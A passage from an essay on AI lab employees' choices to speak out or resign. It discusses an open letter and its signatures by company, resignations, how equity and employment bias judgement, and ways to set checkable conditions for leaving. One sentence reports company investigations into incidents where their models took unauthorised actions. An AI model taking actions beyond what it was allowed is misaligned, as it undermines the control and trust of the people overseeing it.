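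*Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* (2026) reproduces the text and counts 1,224 signatures on the following day. It also quotes an estimate of how many employees had signed at each company:

| Company | Signatures | Share of employees |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 3.3% |
| Google, including DeepMind | 199 | 1.9% |

The estimate relies on staff numbers from LinkedIn, so the percentages are rough. They fit the view that Anthropic attracts more people who worry about the pace of development, but its staff may also have found it easier to sign. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed too. A copy of the list captured on the first day (akrolsmir, 2026, *Pacing the Frontier*) has 867 names and 267 anonymous signatures, so almost a quarter of the signatories didn't want to be identified.

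Soares thought the letter was too mild. Its opening sentence said that AI could create a dramatically better future but that this was not guaranteed. He replied that if experts were arguing over whether a bridge had a small or a very large chance of collapsing, the authorities would close it at once, and its engineers would not begin by promising better commutes. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* agrees that the opening sentence was weak but defends the letter as a compromise between saying more and getting more people to sign.

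The letter shows that employees can raise an alarm together without resigning. It is weaker evidence that they can change their employers' conduct, because Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed it. A harder test would be a demand that a company resisted because meeting it would mean losing money or falling behind. By early September both companies had taken steps to pause training, which is closer to such a test. According to Nolan, this was partly a response to the letter, but the companies were also investigating incidents in which their models had taken unauthorised actions, so it is hard to tell how much the letter contributed.

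Exit and voice supported each other in Coxon's case. Huamani reports that his announcement reached more than 100 million people overnight, an audience few people could have reached by simply declining a job at Anthropic. Two senior colleagues who were staying then confirmed parts of it. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade above 10% and said the company didn't yet have a plan for making superintelligence safe. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team there, said that companies kept building partly out of fear of less responsible competitors. Nolan points out that this support from current employees set Coxon's resignation apart from earlier ones.

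These replies were candid, and the public would have had less reason to believe Coxon without them. But they don't explain why staying is right. Marks's explanation of why companies keep building is the same reasoning Coxon thought was driving the race. The best reason for people like Hubinger and Marks to stay is that they work on the unsolved problem itself and have access to the models they need to study. Whether that reason is good enough depends on how much they influence what the company does with the results, and outsiders can see very little of that influence.

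### How a job can distort judgement

A person who has joined an institution is no longer a neutral judge of whether joining was right. Bengio admits that for years he dismissed warnings about AI because he couldn't face the possibility that his life's work might do harm. Zarkesh describes a similar problem at Anthropic. If the company is justified in racing because its rivals are worse, its staff have a reason to keep believing that the rivals are worse. As competitors came to share more of Anthropic's concerns, Zarkesh found it harder to believe that the company needed to move so fast. Coxon also thought that fear of OpenAI and China was sometimes excessive and helped to justify pushing ahead.

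Joining an institution can distort the ranking that was the reason for joining. The engineer may note at the start that B releases 30 more units than A, and still be repeating this after three years at A without having rechecked B's figures. She could guard against this by writing down, before she starts, what B would have to do for her to rank it above A.

People who leave also face pressures. Someone who has given up a career in protest will find it hard to conclude that the protest was a mistake. Zarkesh grew more convinced after leaving, during three months of conversations with employees of other AI companies, people in AI safety and journalists, and takes this as evidence of how much motivated reasoning had gone unnoticed inside the company. It may be, but joining a different group of people can also change a person's opinions without making them more accurate.

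Pay makes the problem worse because AI companies pay their staff partly in shares or rights to shares, which lose value if the company falls behind. Anthropic was valued at $1.5 trillion when it sold shares to the public, according to Hiscott and Hendrycks. An employee who held $4 million of those shares would lose $1 million if a long pause cut the company's value by a quarter, and might also be asked whether a pause was necessary.

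Coxon left two months before any of his Anthropic equity would have vested, so he had nothing to gain from the company's valuation. Mills reports that he still held equity in OpenAI. Carlsmith accepted that equity could bias him and said he would arrange his finances so that he could afford to leave. When a reader asked why he would take equity at all, he answered that he also cared about what the money could do for charity and for his own family and freedom. He planned to accept it at first and reconsider later.

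That is an honest answer, but postponing the decision makes it harder, because shares are easiest to give up before they are worth much and before one has made plans for the money. Someone whose job is to judge whether a model is safe has the strongest reason to refuse equity or commit it irrevocably to charity, because other people have to rely on that judgement. Pledging the equity to charity doesn't remove the bias completely, since the donor may still want the donation to be large.

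### Setting conditions for leaving in advance

If a job may distort a person's judgement, she should decide before she joins what would make her leave. Carlsmith did some of this. He agreed with Anthropic that he could write freely about AI in his own name, except about his work there, which would need approval. If he couldn't do roughly the amount and type of public writing he wanted, he would treat that as a strong reason to leave. He also said that if he came to think joining was a mistake, he hoped to admit it and leave.

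The condition about writing is the better safeguard. He and his readers can compare what he publishes at Anthropic with what he published before. The other condition relies on the same judgement that the job might distort, so it could fail just when he needed it. Most people's private conditions are of this second kind, though they can often find a version that somebody else could check:

| Hard to check | Easier to check |
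|---|---|
| I will leave if the company stops taking safety seriously | I will leave if it releases a model that has failed its own published safety test |
| I will leave if I have no influence | I will leave after 18 months if I can't name a decision that changed because of me |
| I will leave if I can't speak honestly | I will leave if it stops me from publishing a safety concern that contains no confidential information |

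Even clear conditions don't hold if the person who wrote them can change them whenever they become hard to keep. Anthropic's abandoned commitment to pause is an example on a larger scale. The company may have had good reasons for dropping it, but a promise to stop at a certain point is meant to hold even when there are tempting reasons to continue. An employee can make her promise harder to abandon by giving a copy to a friend outside the industry and saving enough to live on for a year.

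A strict rule about when to leave can also do harm. Suppose a safety researcher has promised to leave if her company releases a model that failed its tests. The company releases one, and she is one of three people who know how to repair the fault. Leaving that week might put many people in danger. But a company in trouble can nearly always find a reason why it needs its most careful employees a little longer, and Hirschman's trap is to accept each of those reasons in turn. To allow for both possibilities, she could agree with her friend in advance that she will leave a fixed time after the breach unless the friend hears the reasons for staying and thinks she should.
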